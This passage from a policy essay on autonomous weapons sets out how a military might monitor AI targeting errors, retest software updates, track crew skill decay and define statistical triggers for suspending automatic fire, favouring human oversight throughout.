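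Deveraux is right that these choices matter, because they largely determine how many civilians the weapon will encounter. But a careful plan can't correct a fault that appears an hour after launch. He also warns against keeping launch authority at unnecessarily high levels. His advice may suit a single drone in an empty valley, but if 50 junior commanders each launch a few drones with the same software, someone above them has to track how many could fail together.

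### Monitoring the machine

Approving a weapon relies on a forecast of how it will perform, and the military should keep checking whether that forecast was right. This requires a log of every object the weapon assessed, including those it did not attack. The log should also contain near misses, such as a bus that the software classified as a missile launcher while the weapon was out of range. Near misses will often outnumber wrongful engagements, so they can reveal a problem before anyone dies. Deveraux suggests a reporting database modelled on the one for military aviation safety.

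The Department of Defense requires further testing after changes to a weapon's software. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. The directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly. These requirements conflict during a war, when updates may come faster than testers can repeat their trials. A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed set of difficult recordings that the developers never see, run every update on it overnight, and restrict the weapon to its safest tasks until the full results are in.

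The human error rate also needs to be remeasured after delegation, because crews can lose skill without practice. Suppose that when the machine took over, crews wrongly engaged four in 1,000 protected objects and the machine wrongly engaged two. Three years later, the crews are out of practice and wrongly engage eight, while the machine wrongly engages six. The machine still makes fewer errors than the crews, but more than they made when it took over. To prevent this, a military could have crews do a tenth of the work by hand, test them every few months on the same recordings as the machine, and keep the original four in 1,000 as the standard.

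### Withdrawing the authority to fire

Commanders who have come to depend on a weapon will find reasons to keep it, so the military should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the weapon. One trigger could be a limit on wrongful engagements, such as six in a batch of 1,000 protected objects. If the machine's true error rate is still two in 1,000 and its errors are independent, only about one batch in 60 will reach that limit by chance. If the rate has risen to eight in 1,000, about four batches in five will reach it.

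But if the machine's error rate has doubled to four per batch, which is no better than the people it replaced, only about one batch in five will reach six errors. A lower warning limit of four would catch that change in more than half of batches, but would also raise a false alarm in about one batch in seven when the rate has not changed. It therefore makes sense to investigate at four errors and suspend at six. The following triggers are illustrative.

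| What happens | What the military does |
|---|---|
| Four wrongful engagements in a batch of 1,000 protected objects | Investigates and reduces the number of weapons in use |
| Six in a batch | Suspends automatic fire |
| Two copies make the same unexplained mistake within a day | Suspends every copy with that software |
| Operators cannot stop a weapon within the approved time | Grounds that type of weapon |
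| The enemy starts using a new decoy or disguise | Bars attacks on that type of target until testers have repeated their trials |
| Crews beat the machine in two tests running | Returns the task to the crews |

These rules can fail when investigations are slow. Suppose a machine assesses 1,000 protected objects a day and its error rate has risen to eight in 1,000. If investigators need three weeks to confirm a mistake, the machine will wrongly engage about 168 protected objects before they confirm the first mistake. A military that can't investigate faster should use the machine less, at least until it has been through several months of fighting.

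Suspending a weapon should be much easier than restoring it. A sergeant who sees a battery track a friendly aircraft should be able to take the battery out of automatic mode at once, but only a senior officer outside the weapons programme should be able to switch it back. The manufacturer may be the first to learn of a fault, but the White House memorandum requires officials to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's approval. A contract can still require the company to report any fault within hours, and the military would need someone on duty with the authority to act on the report.

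If the automatic mode is all that protects a base from missiles, switching it off because of one mistaken shot could lead to more deaths than leaving it on. The plan should therefore specify what replaces the machine in each situation. Over an empty sea, the battery might stay in automatic mode against ballistic missiles only. Near an air route, its crew might have to approve each shot, which will work only if they have kept practising.
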